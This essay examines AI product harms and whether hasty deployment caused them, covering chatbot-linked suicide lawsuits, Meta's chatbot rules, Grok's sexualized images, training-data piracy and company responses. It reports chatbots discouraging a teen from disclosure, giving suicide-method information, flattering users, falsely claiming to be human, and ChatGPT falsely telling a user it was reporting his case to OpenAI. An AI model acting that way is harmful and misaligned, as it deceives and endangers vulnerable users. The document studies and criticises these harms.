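Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to invented characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*, Dawn reported. She sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired the two men in 2024.

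Garcia's claim about haste drew on the founders' reasons for leaving Google, which had refused to release their earlier chatbot. Shazeer told an interviewer in 2023 that large companies saw too much "brand risk" in launching anything fun. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected, at that stage, the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

The defendants settled Garcia's suit on 7 January 2026, along with four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. ABC 17 News reported that the terms were not available. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The settlement means no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

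More testing would probably have added little, because Google's reviewers had already warned in 2023 that users could become attached to chatbots. Keeping children off the product would have been a more direct safeguard, and Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. Nobody can know whether an earlier ban would have saved Setzer, who might have given a false age.

### Raine v. OpenAI

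Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents allege in *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Raine and Raine, 2025) that the chatbot became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family see a warning sign.

The parents allege that Sam Altman moved GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024, one day before a Google event, and personally overruled staff who wanted more time for testing. In *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, Arshad (2025) reports that their lawyers said they would prove OpenAI had rushed the product out to make billions. The Washington Post's reporting supports the claim that testing lasted a single week, but Altman's personal role remains an allegation. The testers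 who complained to the Post were looking for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons, so another month of the same tests would not have covered how the model responds to a teenager in despair.

The Raines' better argument is that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions. They infer this from the system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025. In it, GPT-4o scored 100 percent for handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5 percent in conversations with several turns.

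Single questions are a weak test of a product that people use for hours. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to one sensitive message in 200. It has about a 90 percent chance of passing a test of 20 such messages, but a 92 percent chance of failing at least once over 500 such messages. This assumes that its safeguards work equally well throughout a conversation, but OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued, acknowledges that in long interactions "parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

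The claims about engagement concern GPT-4o's flattery, its expressions of empathy, and its memory, which OpenAI switched on by default. The parents say their son was spending 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025 and eventually exchanged more than 650 messages with it in a day. In October 2025 they amended their complaint to allege that, in the year before his death, OpenAI twice loosened its rules on conversations about self-harm.

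OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company also objected that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. Safeguards matter most for people at high risk, and a long history of suicidal thoughts doesn't rule out that the chatbot contributed. But it does make how much the chatbot contributed very hard to establish.

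The withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 can't explain Raine's death, because its rollout began 13 days afterward. A slightly later launch of GPT-4o wouldn't have helped by itself either, since he started using ChatGPT regularly four months after the model came out. Tests with long conversations might well have found the fault. OpenAI could also have acted on signs it already had. According to the complaint, its moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet nothing stopped the conversations or alerted his parents. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, and that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

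OpenAI later built "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time. OpenAI reported that users in its internal tests had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them, so this protection seems not to have made ChatGPT much less popular. The summaries may have been harder to build for the models of 2024, but the result weakens the idea that making such conversations safer had to slow growth.

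### The later private suits

In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven more suits against OpenAI, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. Four of the seven had died by suicide. One of the groups, Tech Justice Law, attacks iterative deployment itself in its description of the case of the 17-year-old, Amaurie Lacey. It accuses OpenAI of a strategy of releasing powerful products to the public "and learning from what happens".

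Other plaintiffs say ChatGPT drew them into delusions. Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in May 2025 believing he had made a major mathematical discovery. Fortune (2025) reported that another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him stop believing this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the full conversation of about a million words and found that ChatGPT had falsely told Brooks it was reporting the problem to OpenAI.

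Adler also ran automated checks for emotional dependence that OpenAI and MIT had published that March. The checks marked more than 85 percent of a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages as showing unwavering agreement. Two months before this conversation began, OpenAI therefore had a tool that could have flagged it. The company mainly needed to use the tool on real conversations and treat the results as a reason to intervene, rather than spend more time in the laboratory.

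That spring, after OpenAI's study with MIT found worse outcomes among heavy users, safety researchers at the company suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. Those doubts were reasonable, but a reminder to take a break is so mild that it hardly needed proof that heavy use caused the worse outcomes. OpenAI set the idea aside for months, until it had reports of severe effects on some users.

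Better chatbot conversations might not have prevented some deaths. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old policy analyst who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and hid them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. A therapist who learns of an immediate danger can bring in other people, even against the patient's wishes. Chatbots mostly tell the person to call a crisis line, as Ateev Mehrotra, a health researcher at Brown University, complained to Fortune (2025). (In the United States, people can call or text 988.) But if ChatGPT alerted others too readily, some people would stop telling it the truth, and they might not tell anyone else.

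Human reviewers could judge such cases better than software, but there are few reviewers. A tiny team at OpenAI cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

The most recent suits raise the question of whether OpenAI's safety changes have worked. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), his father alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor, romanticized death and did not end the conversation when the boy expressed suicidal thoughts. If he is right, the problem continued even after OpenAI had retired the model at issue in most of the earlier suits and added safeguards.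 In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported another weakness in those safeguards.

The claims have spread beyond mental health. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over advice ChatGPT allegedly gave on reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Testing before release is better suited to catching this kind of harm, because doctors can check whether an answer about a drug is safe.

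A California court combined twelve of the private suits in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. The San Francisco Focal reports that a central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes even if the maker was not careless. If ChatGPT is a service, as OpenAI argues, the families would generally have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

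Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced his paranoia. His estate is suing in federal court over his death, and a separate suit in state court concerns his mother's. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the estate's case while the state case proceeded.

### The nine states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main claim is that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not.

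Like the families, the states accuse OpenAI of moving from one release to the next without enough safety testing and of using its models' sycophancy and imitation of emotion to build dependency. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Following the break-in at Hugging Face, Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

These state suits may be easier to win than the families'. A state that accuses a company of misleading consumers generally has to show that the company's statements were likely to deceive, not that its product caused a particular death. New Mexico won its case against Meta on such grounds. But a victory would also establish less, because a jury could find that OpenAI overstated ChatGPT's safety without deciding how many people it had harmed or whether a later launch would have spared them.

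### Meta's rules for chatbots

Unlike in the other cases, Meta's written rules allowed the behavior that people objected to. On 14 August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta's staff and contractors used it to decide which replies were acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The document allowed chatbots to engage a child in "conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to comment on a child's attractiveness, but prohibited them from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

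According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages on romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He also conceded that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently.

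Stone's explanation is hard to reconcile with three departments' approval of the document. Some approvers may never have read these passages closely, given the document's length. That would still be a serious failure, because people who trained the chatbots relied on the rules.

In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico had filed in its suit against Meta. In the messages, safety staff objected in early 2024 to romantic chatbots for minors. One employee wrote that colleagues had pushed for parental controls to switch the chatbots off, but that the managers in charge had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg. Stone replied that the state had chosen its documents selectively, and that they showed Zuckerberg directing staff not to make sexually explicit chatbots available to younger users. Both accounts can be true, since a ban on sexually explicit chatbots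 could still allow romantic ones.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the day after the report. Two weeks later Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and a spokeswoman called the earlier approach a mistake. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version.

Horwitz also reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke. A Meta chatbot with the persona of a young woman repeatedly told him it was real and invited him to an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train to New York and died of his injuries three days later. Meta's rules did not require its chatbots to tell the truth about such things.

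Longer testing would not have prevented either problem, because testers look for departures from a company's rules, and Meta's rules allowed the behavior. Meta needed no new research to forbid its chatbots from engaging in romance with minors or falsely claiming to be human. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Zuckerberg pushed for looser limits to make the chatbots more engaging, though Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. If the Journal was right, pursuing a goal other than engagement would have mattered most.

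### OpenAI's estimates

Individual cases do not show how common such distress is among users. OpenAI published the first large estimates on 27 October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The Decoder converted these estimates into numbers of people using OpenAI's weekly user count, which was about 800 million at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
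|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, had clinicians review them, and measured how often conversations matched, without anyone diagnosing the users.

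OpenAI explains in a footnote that because these conversations are rare, even a very accurate detector will raise many false alarms. Suppose 400,000 of the 800 million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector catches 80 percent of them, flagging 320,000 and missing 80,000. If it also wrongly flags just 0.03 percent of everyone else, that adds about 240,000 people. The total would match the published 560,000, but more than 40 percent of those people would be false alarms. OpenAI has not published the error rates outsiders would need to correct the figure.

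Even an exact count would not show that ChatGPT caused the distress, because many people think about suicide without ever using a chatbot. In a large US government survey, about 1.4 percent of adults reported having made a suicide plan during 2023. If ChatGPT's users were like American adults, and each person with a plan mentioned it to the chatbot in five or six weeks of the year, about 0.15 percent of users would do so each week. That would match OpenAI's figure even if the chatbot had not contributed to anyone's distress. The figure would also be the same if ChatGPT made some of these people worse and helped others. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers would need to follow similar people who use chatbots to different degrees.

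The estimates show how many people a small fault could reach. OpenAI reported that on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, its October version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the August version. On conversations about suicide and self-harm, the score rose from 77 to 91 percent. OpenAI wrote both the tests and the guides it trained the model to follow, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 percent of the replies they rated. Still, the scores improved greatly in about two months.

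This is some of the best evidence that a later launch could have helped. If OpenAI had done the work before it released GPT-5 in August, users in crisis would have had the better version from the start. The company might answer that a delay would have left people using GPT-4o, a worse model, for longer. OpenAI also used data from real conversations to find the risks, but it already had hundreds of millions of users and did not need to release a new model to study them.

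OpenAI has not updated the three rates since. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February that ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users. If the rates had stayed the same, about 630,000 people a week would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million signs of suicidal planning. The rates may well have changed, because OpenAI has replaced its models and improved its detectors.

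### Clinical and population studies

Doctors have described individual cases in more detail than the lawsuits usually provide. In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, reported on a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which encouraged her. She was also short of sleep and taking prescribed stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis, so even in this well-documented case the doctors could not isolate the chatbot's effect.

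Danish psychiatrists led by Søren Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, most often worsened delusions. The true number is probably higher, because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots. Everyone in the study was already a psychiatric patient, so it can't give a rate for the general public, and some of the 38 might have deteriorated anyway.

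Anthropic researchers used automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In early 2026 they reported that about one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. They measured potential rather than confirmed harm. Users tended to rate the worrying conversations more favorably than others, which suggests that companies cannot rely on user ratings to find them.

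Survey evidence is mixed. Roy Perlis and colleagues surveyed 20,847 American adults in 2025 and found that people who used generative AI daily had about 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. Daily use may contribute to depression, but depression may just as easily lead people to use AI. Ryan McBain and colleagues found that about 13 percent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used generative AI for advice when they were sad, angry or nervous, and that 93 percent of those users said it had helped. People can be wrong about what helps them, as the research on flattery shows, but many of these young people may have had no one else to ask.

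National suicide statistics are too coarse to show whether chatbots have raised or lowered the number of suicides. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year, and chance typically moves that total by about 220. If chatbots contributed to 200 additional deaths in a year, or prevented 200, the change would be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

Randomized trials provide better evidence about cause, but so far they have been small and short. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano assigned 183 people either to talk to the companion chatbot Replika for ten minutes a day or to play word games. After three weeks, they found no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships. This is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots harm the average user. But a trial of this size would probably miss a harm that affects one person in a thousand, and ten minutes a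 day is far less than the hours of use described in the lawsuits.

The best evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot developed slowly for a medical purpose. Researchers at Dartmouth College began work on it in 2019 and trained it on therapeutic conversations written with the help of clinicians. In a trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, Michael Heinz and colleagues gave half of them access to Therabot for four weeks and put the others on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent in those who used Therabot, significantly more than in those on the waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in if someone was in danger. The trial doesn't show that ChatGPT would do as well, or that Therabot would be safe without staff monitoring it.

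## Harms to people who did not choose the product

A girl whose classmate gives her photograph to an image generator is not a customer, so she can't stop using the product, complain or switch to a rival as a chatbot user could. She never accepted the risk, and the company can't undo the harm by deleting the generated image, since anyone who saw it may have kept a copy. This kind of harm fails at least two of the four conditions for fixing problems later, consent and reversal.

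Everyone who makes such a picture also counts as one more active user, so this fault raises engagement metrics and looks like success. Faults that annoy users, by contrast, lower those metrics and get attention.

Some harm to outsiders comes from the technology itself rather than from haste or growth targets, and critics often fail to separate the two. In the introduction to its 2023 survey of such harms, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, blames companies' rapid deployment of untested tools. The survey covers scams, false information, faked pictures, climate change and lost jobs (Fergusson, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI's Impact & Paths Forward*). Some of these harms would have happened however carefully companies released the technology. The survey traces deepfakes, realistic fake images or videos of real people, to 2017, when hobbyists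 were making them with free software. One can separate the two kinds of harm by asking what would have happened if the company had taken another year, or had not been chasing users.

### Grok and "user active seconds"

Musk's xAI launched Grok in 2023 as a chatbot that would answer "spicy" questions its rivals refused. For a long time it ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's list of free apps. After leaving his government post in May 2025, Musk was constantly at xAI's offices and pressed to make Grok more popular. In meetings, he repeatedly championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to the chatbot, according to two people interviewed for *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin.

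Weeks later, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious animated companion. Its instructions, which the Post obtained and verified, told it to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's undivided adoration. Another companion's instructions suggested asking a fun question or telling a random story whenever the conversation stalled.

By the summer of 2025, the company had also loosened its rules on sexual material. It had originally told staff to skip such content when they labeled training examples, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. One person who worked on the image generator said that users had often asked Grok to undress someone since the spring, and estimated that it complied about 90 percent of the time.

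Safety staff at X, the social network xAI owned, repeatedly warned managers that the tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. They also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. X's usual filter for child abuse material compares each upload with a database of known illegal images, so it does not automatically catch a picture Grok has just made.

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three members. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) compares this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. The comparison is a little unfair, because that team dealt with dangers such as cyberweapons and X had separate safety teams. But three of the senior employees responsible for preventing other widespread harms announced their departures in early December.

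Most of this account comes from former employees, some of them anonymous, and neither Musk nor xAI answered the Post's detailed questions. But the public record supports the claim that the company had warning. Branch (2026) notes in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* that Grok's image tool was already producing nonconsensual sexual images in August 2024. In June 2025, a post on X about Grok's willingness to alter photographs of real women drew more than 27 million views. In December, xAI still built its editing tools into X for everyone with an account.

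### Counting the images

On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded Grok's X account with requests to alter photographs of women and children, and Grok posted the results publicly. Over the next nine days it posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

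The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, separately estimated how many of the images were sexualized. The Times ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Times conservatively estimated that 41 percent of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

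The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million Grok had made over 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it counted 12,995 of them (65 percent) as sexualized, which works out to about three million of the full 4.6 million. This figure is higher partly because the Center included men and children and counted anyone shown in underwear or swimwear.

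The sample contained 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children. Each sampled image stands for 230 others, so the estimated total is about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Errors in judging age from a picture could move the figure further in either direction.

Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center did not assess whether the people shown had consented. Some users, like Musk, were altering pictures of themselves, so Branch is wrong to describe all three million images as nonconsensual. But even if only one in ten of the Times's 1.8 million images was made without consent, that would be 180,000 in nine days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak.

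Many of the women were ordinary users of X. On 5 January, one of them wrote "Immediately delete this" and "I didn't give you my permission" under a picture of herself.

### xAI's response

On 8 January X limited image generation on the network to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Virginia's attorney general later argued that this "simply made that generation profitable". On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and Politis' *'X' Rated* reported that the restriction also applied to paying subscribers. X also said it had removed the sexualized images of children and banned the users who had made them. The standalone Grok app reportedly continued to undress real people (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). The company had promised to block such images in the app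 only where they were illegal, and the Post found that Americans could still make them.

The first restriction on Grok came eight days after Musk's post. Microsoft took about as long to restrict Bing's chatbot in 2023, which was fast enough because the harm was small. The Times estimated that Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day, so even a fix within 24 hours would have come too late for many people.

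Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His statement was narrower than the accusation, because the Center had counted sexualized images, not only nude ones. He added that "adversarial hacking" sometimes made Grok behave unexpectedly and that the company fixed such bugs immediately. But most of the huge number of requests on X in January were plain ones that required no hacking.

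In July xAI sued a 67-year-old user in Texas whom it accused of using Grok to sexualize images of adults and children, according to 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI après des demandes de deepfakes* (2026). People who make such images deserve much of the blame, but xAI is also responsible because its own staff had warned it that users would make them.

xAI began recruiting more safety staff after the scandal. In June, however, *Wired* found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's website (Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026)). Reuters found that Grok would sexualize pictures of people even when the user said they had not consented, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) recalled in October.

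Grok does not seem to have lost users over the episode. On 6 January X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the network's history, without mentioning the images. Downloads of the app between 1 and 19 January were 72 percent higher than in the same period of December. Monthly users of Grok's features rose from about 89 million at the end of 2025 to 117 million in March (EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026)). A new model and general publicity may explain much of that growth, but a manager watching only these numbers would have had no reason to intervene.

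### Investigations and lawsuits

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Other authorities have moved more slowly.

| Authority | First formal step | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK media regulator | Investigation, 12 January 2026 | Open in October, with no findings |
| European Commission | Investigation, 26 January 2026 | Undecided in early December |
| French prosecutors | Investigation of X, January 2025, later extended to Grok | X's Paris offices searched in February 2026; investigating judges in charge since May |
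| California attorney general | Investigation, January 2026 | No lawsuit by 23 November |
| Virginia and Oregon attorneys general | Lawsuits, 23 November 2026 | Pending |

Ofcom can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. In October, Ofcom narrowed its inquiry to illegal content after X closed gaps in the age checks on pornography, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026) reports that the inquiry does not cover xAI and that Ofcom has limited legal power over illegal images made with standalone chatbots. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, has asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards in Grok, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026).

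The European case depends on whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its network (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and had rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item" in one of them. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in December, but she doubts that new rules will help if regulators do not enforce the existing ones.

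The broader French inquiry also covers X's algorithms and data. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported that Musk did not appear when prosecutors summoned him in April, and that they have asked the judges to place him and his companies under formal investigation.

In January, 35 US state attorneys general wrote to xAI, acknowledging that other AI platforms had similar problems but saying that Grok "merits special attention" (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2026, *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*). Virginia and Oregon then brought the first state lawsuits (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). They sued SpaceX because it now owns xAI, which has become SpaceX Super Intelligence. Virginia alleges that the company removed standard safeguards to win users for a "lagging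 product", and that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". It also alleges that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a child.

The company responded that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" misused its tools (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Both suits rely heavily on press investigations, so the most useful new evidence may come from the internal documents the states obtain.

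Vergnolle writes that Grok's guardrails were missing "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". Of these three, speed was probably the least important, because another year of testing would mainly have confirmed what xAI's staff and millions of X users already knew. Most large AI companies strictly limited the editing of pictures of real people, and xAI could have done the same. Determined abusers would still have found other tools, so the technology accounts for some of the harm. But the public flood of abusive images in January 2026 resulted from how permissive xAI chose to make the product while it was trying to gain users.

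### Books taken for training

AI companies also copied huge numbers of books, articles and pictures to train their models, without asking the people who had made them. Most of the legal argument over this copying came afterwards.

The companies' main defense in the United States is fair use, which permits some copying without a license. Courts consider, among other things, what the copying is for and whether it damages the market for the original. In 2015 an appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search index. The companies argue that a model learns patterns from a book, much as a human reader does, and uses them to write something new. They also say that asking every author for permission would be unworkable. OpenAI told a House of Lords committee that training leading models without copyrighted material would be "impossible".

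Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Judge William Alsup ruled on both methods in June 2025:

- Training a model on the authors' books was fair use, because the purpose was so different from that of the originals.
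- Scanning books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use.
- Downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not.

He added that buying a book would not excuse having stolen it earlier, though it might reduce the damages. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books, so he did not have to rule on that.

The law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work, depending on how deliberate the copying was. Roughly 482,000 works qualified, so Anthropic faced damages of about $360 million to $72 billion. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before deducting legal fees, and to destroy the pirated files. It did not have to withdraw any models. Anthropic emphasized that the court had found its training lawful.

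At $20 each, seven million books would have cost $140 million, more than the $124 million Anthropic raised in its first big funding round, in 2021. By the time it settled, Anthropic had just raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The settlement cost far more than the books would have, but it came when the company could afford it. For a young company that expects to grow this much, paying later can look sensible even at a far higher price. The authors had no say in that decision, and the settlement excluded many of the pirated copies, for instance because nobody had registered the copyright in time.

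Alsup's ruling separates the harms of haste from those of the technology. Anthropic's piracy was a shortcut, and its later purchases showed that a slower, lawful way to acquire books existed. But a novelist may also lose sales to books written by machines, and she loses just as much if the company paid for its copy of her novel. Two days later, in a similar case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed with Alsup about this second harm. Meta won because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of damage to their market, but Chhabria thought that such damage would often make training without permission illegal.

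### Music, election advertising and jobs

Fraud with AI-made music takes money from other musicians. Streaming services typically divide a pool of revenue according to how often people play each track. A fraudster uploads thousands of generated songs and has software play them repeatedly, which leaves less for everyone else. Deezer, a French service, reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks account for 1 to 3 percent of listening, and up to 85 percent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. At 2 percent of listening, the fraud would divert up to about €1.7 million from a pool of €100 million if nobody caught it.

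Music generators make this fraud easier because they produce songs cheaply, and a few plays on each of many songs attract less suspicion than a million plays of one. The companies that make the generators could limit bulk production, but releasing the generators more slowly would probably only have postponed the problem. Streaming services are better placed to stop the fraud, since they can see the fake listening. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations.

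Political campaigns are also responsible for their own use of AI. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) covers the November 2026 US midterm elections and reports that campaigns spent less than one three-thousandth as much in 2024. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 percent did not disclose it, according to Fortune. An undisclosed video need not be deceptive, since some campaigns used AI only in place of stock footage, but others invented speech, including a monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. AI companies can put hidden marks in the videos their tools make or refuse to imitate real candidates, and a company in a hurry may neglect both. But a campaign that wants to hide its use of AI can choose another tool, so disclosure laws would probably help more than delaying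 a product's launch.

The evidence on young people's jobs is mixed. In the United States, *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, though it saw no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weaker economy, was at least partly responsible.

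These findings can all be true, because employers may stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone. None of the studies can show how many of the missing jobs are due to AI. Unlike the Grok images, lost jobs can result from a product that works as intended. If a program can do a junior analyst's work well, employers will hire fewer junior analysts even if its maker spent years testing it.

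How fast AI spreads still matters to the people affected. A student who chose her degree in 2021 could hardly have planned for ChatGPT, and a slower spread of AI through offices would have given her more time to change course. OpenAI argues for releasing AI in steps partly because doing so gives people that time. Even a long warning would do little for outsiders such as the owners of websites that AI agents enter without permission, since they have no say in what the agents do.

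## How companies acknowledge and repair harm

When harms from their products have become public, AI companies have responded in five main ways, often combining several. Some of these responses concede much more than others.

- An apology expresses regret. In April 2026 Sam Altman apologized because OpenAI had not told the police about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada. He conceded a specific omission, but not that the law required a call or that one would have prevented the killings.
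- A technical explanation identifies a fault in the product. OpenAI's August 2025 statement that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations conceded such a fault, but did not connect it to any particular death.
- A product change concedes that the company could make the product safer, whatever reason it gives. Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025.
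- A settlement ends a lawsuit, usually for money, and need not concede anything about the facts. The public filings on the January 2026 settlements by Character.AI and Google contained no admission of liability.
- In a denial in court, a company rejects legal responsibility. OpenAI attributed Adam Raine's death to his "misuse" of ChatGPT.

### From an admission to a teen product

OpenAI's response to users in distress is the best documented. On 26 August 2025, the company said that ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that broke its own rules after many messages. It also admitted that its filters sometimes let harmful replies through because they rated a conversation as less serious than it was. OpenAI said its goal "isn't to hold people's attention," but it did track how often users returned.

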